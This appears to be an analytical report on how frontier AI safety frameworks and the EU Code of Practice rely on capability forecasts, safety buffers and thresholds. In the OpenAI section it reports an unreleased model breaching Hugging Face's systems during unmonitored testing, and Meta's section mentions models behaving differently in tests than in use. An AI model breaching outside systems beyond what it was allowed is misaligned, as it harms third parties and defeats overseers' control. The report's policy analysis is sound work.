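# How frontier AI safety frameworks rely on uncertain capability forecasts

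## Safety frameworks and the predictions inside them

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. It describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for them, and the safeguards the company must have ready before it trains or releases such a model. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, wrote the first of these policies with events in mind that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

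These policies are unusual as safety rules because developers wrote them for models that did not yet exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, concedes that nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model in that way. Limits on training computation would be easy to measure but are a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms let smaller models do more. Most developers have chosen an option between these two, the capability threshold, which describes a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

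### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have. Anthropic, which METR had advised, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19 of that year. OpenAI published the first version of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on December 18, and Google DeepMind adopted a similar policy some months later.

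Governments then turned a practice of three companies into something closer to an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced on May 21, 2024, and promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to monitor how close their models were to breaching them, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

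Four more companies joined later. Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine used capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks.

### How an if-then commitment works

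Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which require safeguard Y to be in place if a model can do X. If the safeguard is not ready, the developer delays the model.

Biological weapons are the usual example. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author had worked with METR on the original idea, describes a hypothetical malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model reaches the threshold if it could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance (more than 10 percent, for instance) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

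Once a model can do that, determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer needs both protections because anyone with the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release or even keep the model.

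Rules of this kind are attractive partly for political reasons. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can sign the same promise. The first expects strong safeguards soon, and the second expects to run a few tests. They don't have to agree on timing, so the rule appears to need no forecast. METR made the same case in 2023, saying that the scheme halts development at the right moment "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

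Even a perfect test describes only one model on one day, so a developer that wants its safeguards ready in time also has to make at least four predictions about what happens after that day.

### Four predictions in a conditional rule

**When to test next.** Models keep changing after a test as developers train them further and users find better prompts and attach new tools. Developers must therefore decide how much change is safe before the next test. In 2023, Anthropic chose to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI chose to retest whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. Both companies were guessing that no dangerous capability would appear between tests.

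A safety buffer is a margin between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. It exists to absorb errors in testing and growth between tests. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, wider than the fourfold growth it allowed between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D, and the tests trigger at D/6. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger, grows fourfold, and is caught at its next test at about two thirds of D, with a little room left. But if the tests are less sensitive than their designers believed and in fact trigger at D/3, a model that falls just short of the trigger could reach about four thirds of D, past the dangerous level, before its next test.

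The scheme therefore works only if the developer can say roughly where D is, and nobody had built a model at that level. Anthropic admitted that its policy involved "building the airplane while flying it". Turning the buffer into an actual test is harder still. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic planned tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, and set the trigger at passing half the tasks. It called this threshold conservative and chose it to provide the buffer. Anyone relating half the tasks to a factor of six in effective compute has to rely on judgement.

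Some safeguards take a long time to build and check before a developer can rely on them. OpenAI gave the need for this lead time as the reason to forecast risks. Developers can gain time by setting an early warning threshold, a capability level below the dangerous one that triggers preparation. This helps only if models take longer to get from the warning level to the dangerous level than developers take to build and check the safeguard.

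The buffer built into a warning test may not leave a company enough time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a ninefold rise in effective compute in a year to illustrate normal progress. At that pace, models would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months, and at double that rate of progress, in about five. Yet in 2023 Anthropic guessed that security good enough for the safety level after next, where even governments should find theft prohibitively costly, would need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". A warning test with a sixfold buffer doesn't give that much notice, so a company that wants such security on time has to start on the basis of a forecast, while its tests still show nothing alarming.

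Anthropic's first policy required certain security measures before the company trained a dangerous model. Because nobody can test a model before training it, the company committed to producing internal forecasts before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next level. The forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and were not binding.

OpenAI went further by applying its rules when a model either reached a given level of risk or was "forecasted to reach" it. It described a hypothetical case in which its staff discover a much better prompting technique, rerun their projections, and conclude that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. Training then stops until safeguards are ready, even though no test has shown the ability. Anthropic's 2026 text has a similar provision for AI research,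 whose threshold can be met if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress.

### Forecast, evaluation and determination

People often confuse three things when they say that a model is or is not dangerous. A capability forecast predicts what future models will be able to do and when, ideally with a probability. A capability evaluation tests what an existing model can do. A determination is a company's formal decision about whether a model has met a threshold.

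Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are a scale on which each step brings stricter safeguards. In September 2023, just after placing Claude 2 at the second level, Anthropic wrote that there was "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify" for ASL-3, and that the ASL-3 requirements might start to apply "in the next year or two". Anthropic gave no probability for the warning about the next generation, so no outcome could have shown it to be wrong.

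That next generation was Claude 3, and its evaluation included a trial of uplift, meaning how much more successful people are at a task with the model than with other tools. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, people answering harmful biology questions with an unguarded version of the model were faster and slightly more accurate than people with internet search alone. The difference disappeared when the model's safeguards were on. On some experimental tests of biological design, the new model did worse than its predecessor, which Anthropic took as a hint that its testers had not drawn out everything the model could do.

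Anthropic determined that Claude 3 had not met even the most conservative biological thresholds, and the expert consultants agreed. If the model had passed the tests, that would only have started a discussion among experts about whether the danger was real, because Anthropic had deliberately set the thresholds low.

Keeping the three apart matters more as models improve, because a good evaluation can still leave the determination open. Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes do not show that the risk is high. It has responded with precautionary activation, applying stronger safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as it did with its ASL-3 measures in May 2025. Slower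 studies are better, but more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory trial finishes, and applying its results to them requires another forecast.

### Acting too late and acting too early

A developer acts too late if a model has the dangerous ability before the safeguard is in place, and too early if it imposes the safeguard, or delays the model, before the ability exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents the if-then structure as a way to avoid both mistakes. METR worried from the start about tests that would either miss the early signs or "constantly sound false alarms".

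Acting too late and being too cautious harm different people. If a company is late with protection against biological misuse, the victims are members of the public, most of whom had no say in the decision and may never have used the model. The harm may also be irreversible. An unneeded delay first affects the developer, through extra engineering work and lost sales. It also affects customers, because the skills that would help a weapon-maker are close to those that help medical researchers, and a filter meant to stop weapon-makers will sometimes refuse researchers. But a company can usually lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary.

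This gives the company that makes the forecast an uneven incentive. It bears nearly all the financial cost of a delay but only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will tend to see doubtful evidence as reassuring. The Carnegie primer says that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

There is a serious argument against pausing too early. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the public may end up less safe. In 2023, METR suggested an exception for this situation, which a company would have to invoke openly. Anthropic gave the same worry as a main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The rewritten policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it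 no longer promises to follow alone. The worry is reasonable, but a company under commercial pressure would also find it the easiest one to accept, so it matters who judges whether the exception applies.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A wider buffer, for example, makes late responses less common but false alarms more common. To reduce both errors, a developer needs better information about future capabilities.

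How much trust the frameworks deserve therefore depends on three factual questions. How accurate have predictions been in cases where someone recorded a date or a probability and the outcome is now known? How have companies and governments acted on their forecasts, especially when the evidence was weak and waiting had serious downsides? What still works when a forecast fails? On the last question, the Carnegie primer suggests that some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, could help against so many different threats that a developer would not need to predict correctly which one will arise.

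## Company policies: where the texts rely on prediction

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI put figures on some of their predictions, such as how much a model could grow before the next test. Anthropic has since removed most of its figures, but its staff still have to judge how far a model is from a dangerous level and how fast it will get there. Outsiders now find those judgements harder to check, because it is more difficult to show that a model was not "sufficiently far away" from a threshold than to show that a sixfold buffer was wrong.

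### Anthropic's buffer and what replaced it

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that its staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Staff could not confidently predict the margin with the methods of the time, so they relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. Without these techniques, a model looks weaker than it is, and a forecast based on its scores starts too low.

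Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, partly because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. This judgment is itself a forecast. Anthropic added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

The second version of the policy, published the same day, dropped the buffer. Anthropic explained in its change log that the science of evaluation was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". The company kept the fourfold trigger for retesting but lengthened the interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six. Anthropic therefore allowed more growth between tests while removing the stated margin for that growth, though better tests may well have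 been worth the longer wait.

In place of the buffer, Anthropic's version 2.2, in force from May 2025, had staff first make a quick assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested fully. A model met that description if it had either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for how much they add.

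The compute trigger is hard to calculate exactly. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that a baseline model would get from K times as much training computation. To work out K, staff need to know how performance on those tasks responds to computation, and Anthropic called that an open research question.

A model that met either condition went through a comprehensive assessment. Staff had to identify the likely threats and provide strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats required, even when researchers with a realistic attacker's resources worked on a version without safety training. They had to support the conclusion that the model would probably not reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", a condition that depends on which advances the company expected.

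Staff also had to make "informal forecasts" of whether further training and elicitation (efforts to draw out a model's full abilities) would improve the results before the next full round of tests. A footnote called for two estimates: how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would perform on the same tasks when next tested. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they weren't reliable enough for this in 2025. The second estimate would have been easy to score, since it concerned the same tasks at a roughly known date. But the clause didn't call for a probability, or for anyone to compare the estimate with the later result.

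The rule was more reliable than the forecasts behind it because version 2.2 put the burden of proof on staff. Unless they could show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to activate safeguards as a precaution. If a model was only just below the threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready.

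This protects people when a company admits that its forecast is vague, but less so when the forecast is confident and wrong. If a model turned out to need safeguards Anthropic did not yet have, version 2.2 provided for interim measures of equivalent strength. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the weakness was in security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

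### Risk Reports and the forecast about competitors

Anthropic had meanwhile been giving up on specifying tests far in advance. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In version 3.4 of its policy, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests that will show whether a model has passed a threshold, or on the safeguards that will then be necessary. The policy now describes the kind of argument a developer should make at each threshold.

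Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy doesn't put a figure on "significantly", so these decisions rely on judgement rather than the earlier fourfold trigger.

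In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also describe changes in its safeguards and reconsider decisions to use certain models internally between reports, in light of what it has learned since. It publicly grades its progress on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work, and in April 2026 it recorded two of those goals as achieved. It has no matching duty to grade its earlier expectations of what its models would be able to do.

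Some thresholds still rely on prediction, including the one for AI research, which uses an "observe or expect" test. The company reworded that threshold twice between February and July 2026 because it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The 2026 rewrite also made one of Anthropic's promises depend on a forecast about other companies. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model past the AI research threshold, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions apply. Competitors don't usually announce what they are training, so clear evidence may be rare, and without it the promise does not apply. Uncertainty about competitors therefore leads to less caution under this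 clause, whereas uncertainty about a model's abilities led to more under version 2.2. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the rewrite of August 2026

In December 2023, OpenAI described its first framework as processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". It summarized the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as "tracking and preparing for frontier capabilities" instead. This version has two main thresholds, High and Critical. Models at High need safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development.

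Staff rely on prediction when they decide what to test. The framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, so staff need some idea of a system's abilities before they evaluate it. If they underestimate those abilities, they may never run the tests that would correct the mistake.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, praised the framework for being better organised than its predecessor and for addressing misaligned models used inside the company. But it criticised the framework as one that "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI gave no level of assurance for its safeguards. OpenAI had also not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level.

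On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its upcoming model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Models were now approaching or reaching capability levels that had been hypothetical when the framework was written.

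The other reason for the rewrite was that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made this faulty prediction, which had no date or probability attached, as part of an ordinary decision about which models to monitor.

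OpenAI's new rule requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI still has to judge whether a new model is at least as capable as Sol. But its staff can test Sol, and this comparison should be easier than deciding from scratch how dangerous the new model might be.

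OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets protections according to how a model is being used. Researchers keep models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. Alignment tests and close monitoring apply once staff use a model internally, and protections against large-scale misuse apply after release. The company knows which stage a model is in, so these protections depend less on forecasting its abilities.

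OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published this document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so a change to the Preparedness Framework could affect both documents.

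### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes dangerous abilities as critical capability levels. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version defines an alert threshold for its early warning tests, which a model reaches when its results suggest it may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

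To set the alert, a company has to predict how much scores will improve between rounds of testing. If a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the dangerous level, and the company expects a gain of at most 15 points before it tests again, it would set the alert at 65. If the true gain is 25 points, a model that scored 64 without raising an alert will reach 89 by the next test.

Google DeepMind allowed for this kind of error by saying it might test more often, or move the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety buffer was no longer adequate. That should work when progress speeds up over several rounds of testing, but not when a model jumps past the critical level between two tests, because the company would see the faster progress only afterward.

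### Meta's comparison with similar models

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) has the most explicit procedure for predicting what a particular model will do. For each frontier model, staff write down its expected capabilities, expected computation and planned release. They compare these with existing models from Meta and other companies to find a "reference class" of similar models. During development, they track the new model against expectations based on that class and use the results to decide when to run further tests.

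It is sensible to predict an ordinary new model's capabilities by starting from similar models. This works less well for a model stronger than any other, because no existing model is closely comparable. A leading developer would therefore have the poorest reference class for the models whose capabilities it most needs to predict.

Meta also has to predict capabilities to decide which models the framework covers. A model counts as frontier if it is "reasonably likely" to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also counts if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 computing operations. The second criterion is useful because it covers a large model even if staff don't expect it to meet the first.

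To assess cyberattack risk, Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges that involve a single target and few defences. If the model, given ten attempts at each challenge, solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that its risk is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and will not deploy it until staff have tested it on harder tasks, such as breaking into a defended network of several machines. A strong result therefore delays the release even if everyone had forecast a weak one.

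Meta tests for an acceleration in AI progress using past benchmark results. It would consider progress substantially faster than before if a model reached the top of new benchmarks within six months of their release, across several areas such as mathematics and scientific knowledge. This would have to happen on at least two of the latest benchmarks in each area within 18 months. Anyone can use published scores to check whether the criteria are met, but the result depends on how hard people make new benchmarks. Meta could also only confirm an acceleration after it had been under way for some time.

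Meta includes failures of prediction among its loss-of-control scenarios. In one, new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. In another, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. Meta also admits that it cannot anticipate every threat, and notes "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how capabilities will develop and when. Even so, it must review the framework at least once a year and assess whether the text will be adequate for the next 12 months of development and use.

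Meta has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In the first version, from February 2025, a Critical rating meant "Stop" and a High rating meant "Do not release". The 2026 version replaces these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It widens the main test for both ratings from models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to models that could "substantially contribute" to one. More models should now trigger the rules, but Meta can still develop and deploy them if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta therefore relies more on predicting how well its safeguards will withstand attacks.

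### METR's template for smaller developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose systems are still behind the leading ones. It binds a company only if the company adopts it, and it relies on forecasts more explicitly than the large companies' current policies do.

A developer using the template begins with inexpensive tests. It compares its models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with limits set below the scores of the best systems of early 2024. It also sets limits, which are lower, on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. As long as a model stays under all the limits and has had no special training on chemical or biological data, the developer treats it as safe with respect to catastrophic risk. This starting point is prudent because people already have experience with models at that level.

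The developer then fits scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with training computation, and uses them to estimate how much computation a model would need to exceed each limit. The responsible team gives the chief executive and staff periodic forecasts of when a model may exceed the limits. Every three to six months, the developer shares its test scores and its scaling laws or estimates with an outside auditor.

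The template's reference scores show how such an estimate could go wrong. On BioLP-Bench, a test about biological laboratory protocols, METR lists 20 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 33 percent for OpenAI's o1, and 38.4 percent for the average expert. OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o, and o1 closed about 70 percent of the gap between GPT-4o and the average expert. Much of what was new in o1 came from training it to reason at length before answering, which a curve fitted to the computation used for earlier models would probably have missed.

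Once a model exceeds any of the limits, stricter rules apply. Before training a larger model, the developer must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next increase will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside organisation must review and approve the case. The developer must not scale beyond what the approved case covers, and must repeat its full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months.

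Under these rules, a weak forecast can delay the developer, because it cannot train further until it has convinced an outsider. Anthropic's version 2.2 also put the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic's executives made the final decision. One difficulty with METR's approach is that the outsider needs enough expertise and access to find flaws in a forecast that the developer wants approved. METR warns that the stricter half of the template may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models.

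### The policies compared

The table lists the main predictions in each text. The fifth column covers cases where a model turns out to be more capable than the company expected, which is the kind of error that puts the public at risk.

| Policy | What it requires staff to predict | Method | How it expresses uncertainty | What follows if the model is stronger than expected | Must the company score past predictions? |
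|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Whether a model will reach a threshold before the next full tests | Capability tests and informal forecasts | In words, such as "unlikely" and "sufficiently far away" | Interim safeguards, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Whether AI progress will speed up sharply, and whether competitors will soon have a similar model | Written arguments and evidence in Risk Reports | In words, with an admission that it cannot specify future tests in detail | A new published analysis, within 30 days for some internal models | No, but it grades its safety goals and reviews some past decisions |
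| OpenAI (2025; rewrite announced in August 2026) | Which deployments have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Staff judgement, followed by capability tests | In words | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Whether a model will reach a critical level before the next tests | Early warning tests with an alert threshold | A safety buffer with no stated size | More frequent tests or a different alert threshold | No |
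| Meta, version 2 (2026) | The capabilities of a planned model, and whether the framework will be adequate for 12 months | Comparison with similar models, and workshops with experts | In words, with an admission that some threats are unforeseeable | More tests, and for cyberattacks a provisional high rating that blocks deployment | No |
| METR's template | The training computation at which a model would exceed a limit | Scaling laws | Conservative limits and a safety margin, with no required error range | Stricter rules, and a halt until safeguards are ready | No |

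None of these policies requires a company to compare its capability predictions with what later happened, although several produce predictions that could be checked this way. Meta's staff write down what they expect of each frontier model. A developer following METR's template would give its auditor new estimates every few months. Companies that made the comparison would learn whether events they call "unlikely" happen 5 percent of the time or 30 percent, which would help them decide how wide a buffer to leave.

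### How the December 2025 assessment scored the frameworks

The fullest outside comparison of the company texts is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The assessors gave their reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores.

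Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The assessors also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion, so most developers could improve a good deal by copying their competitors.

Copying one another's best practices would help companies least with risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria closest to prediction. The median score for this group was 17 percent, and the combined best practice reached only 39 percent, compared with 75 percent for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance arrangements from older industries, while methods for analysing risk from frontier AI may still be under development.

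All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. The assessors wanted a probability and a severity of harm, but mostly found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. A company that has not decided how much risk it will tolerate also can't say how accurate its forecasts need to be. Its staff might estimate a 5 percent chance that a model will reach a dangerous level before the next test, but have no rule for deciding whether that is too high.

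Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already identified. Their frameworks concentrate on listed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so even accurate forecasts for those categories would miss dangers outside the list. Stelling and colleagues recommend adding safety margins to thresholds and specifying safeguards in advance, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

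The assessors also found that companies keep a lot of discretion over major steps such as pausing development. The frameworks often qualify these steps with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who has the final say. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The assessors conclude that the frameworks may currently be more useful to companies improving their own practice than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

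These scores measure what companies have written down. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company may do more or less than its framework promises, and the scoring involves subjective judgement. The assessors credited companies for having a commitment without judging its quality. They took their standard from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, so a company with a different view of good risk management could fairly dispute some of the scores.

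Anthropic and Meta have rewritten their frameworks since the assessment. On the same criteria, Anthropic would probably gain points for its new provisions on outside review and lose points for specifying fewer safeguards in advance.

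## Laws and government plans that use capability forecasts

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and to explain the estimate to a regulator. This is stricter than companies' own policies, which mostly let staff decide whether to estimate when a model will reach the next threshold.

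### The forecasting duty in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act only outlines these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details, and a company can follow it to help show that it complies with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, so it must show compliance by other means and does not have to provide a timeline under the Code.

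A signatory first defines tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The signatory then estimates when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. For example, if its most capable model is in the second tier for cyberattacks, it must estimate when it will have one in the third. It must also give its reasons for the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

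Companies have a good deal of freedom over the form of their estimates. An estimate "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts or joint estimates with other companies. Because the wording is "may", a company could probably satisfy the text with "between 2027 and 2031" and no probabilities. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong and doesn't help anyone decide when to start work on a safeguard. The reasons behind an estimate are more useful to a regulator than such a range. If a company assumes that its computing budget will double each year, officials can ask how the date would change if the budget quadruples.

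The company also defines the tiers, which gives it another way to produce a reassuring forecast. If it sets the next tier very high, it can honestly forecast a distant date for reaching it, even if its models will become considerably more dangerous before then.

Signatories must keep their estimates up to date and log any changes. They must also use their best efforts to gather information relevant to the timelines from released models. A signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework and of each update within five business days of confirming it. Over a few years, the Office should therefore collect a series of estimates from each signatory that it could compare with what happened.

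The companies themselves have no explicit duty to make that comparison. The nearest requirement is about safety margins. A signatory deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a margin for the weaknesses of its own assessments, and Samwald and colleagues list the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one thing to consider. A company can only know that accuracy if it has kept its old assessments and checked them. This requirement is closer to a scoring rule than anything in the company policies, although it concerns assessments of risk and does not mention timelines.

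A signatory does not break the Code by missing its own estimate. The drafters accepted that information about future developments is "subject to change". This leniency seems right, since a company penalized for every missed date would give the vaguest estimate it could. But it also means that a company faces few consequences for a careless estimate unless officials press for a better one.

Other parts of the Code attach consequences to predictions more directly. If a risk is acceptable today but the company can reasonably foresee that it soon won't be, the company must take measures to keep the risk acceptable before going ahead. A forecast can therefore delay a model whose current test results are fine, much as it could under OpenAI's first framework. Companies must also consider their models' expected abilities, as well as their current ones, when choosing which attackers their security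 should withstand.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that must describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how its more advanced models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans for them. Six months is short enough that a company should know most of its plans. The estimate of when its models will reach the next tier may cover a much longer period, including work that nobody has started.

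### What companies have published in response

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. The summary sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It also gives no estimate of when OpenAI will reach the next tier in any category. Only OpenAI and the AI Office would know whether the full version contains one.

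The top tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's summary covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework describes its Critical level in nearly the same words. OpenAI published the summary about four months before it announced that Astra had met the Critical level. If the summary had given a probability of reaching the top tier by the end of the year, readers could have compared that estimate with the result within months.

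The summary does cover uncertainty about existing models. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. These practices guard against underestimating a finished model, but they don't show how long the company has to prepare for the next one.

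Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps its alert thresholds and adds a lower set of "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe risks. If a model sets off an alert and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Google also says it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches a level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. This difficulty is real, but safeguards chosen that late need to be quick to build.

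METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a better sense of what a complete answer to the Code would look like than either company's text. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer, with blanks to fill in. For each risk, the developer gives the probability that it will exceed its highest current tier within some number of months. It also gives the dates by which it puts the chance of this at 10, 50 and 90 percent, and explains its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Anyone could later score these estimates against what happened.

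Companies could also produce such figures together, as the Code permits. A taskforce of signatories already meets, and its July 2026 session covered the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A pooled estimate would reveal less about any one company's plans, which might make the companies more candid. But it would be a poor guide to the leading company, whose models will reach a tier before the average company's do.

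### Training compute as a frozen prediction

Legislators also have to decide which models their rules cover, and they have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Legislators who set such a threshold are predicting that dangerous abilities will mostly appear above it, and that prediction stays in the statute even after the technology changes.

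Compute has an advantage as a legal trigger because a developer knows before training how many chips it has reserved and for how long. The AI Act uses this by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. A signatory then has at most four more weeks to confirm its safety framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release.

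The EU's threshold also worked reasonably well at first. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold captured every frontier model as of July 2025 and that it might change.

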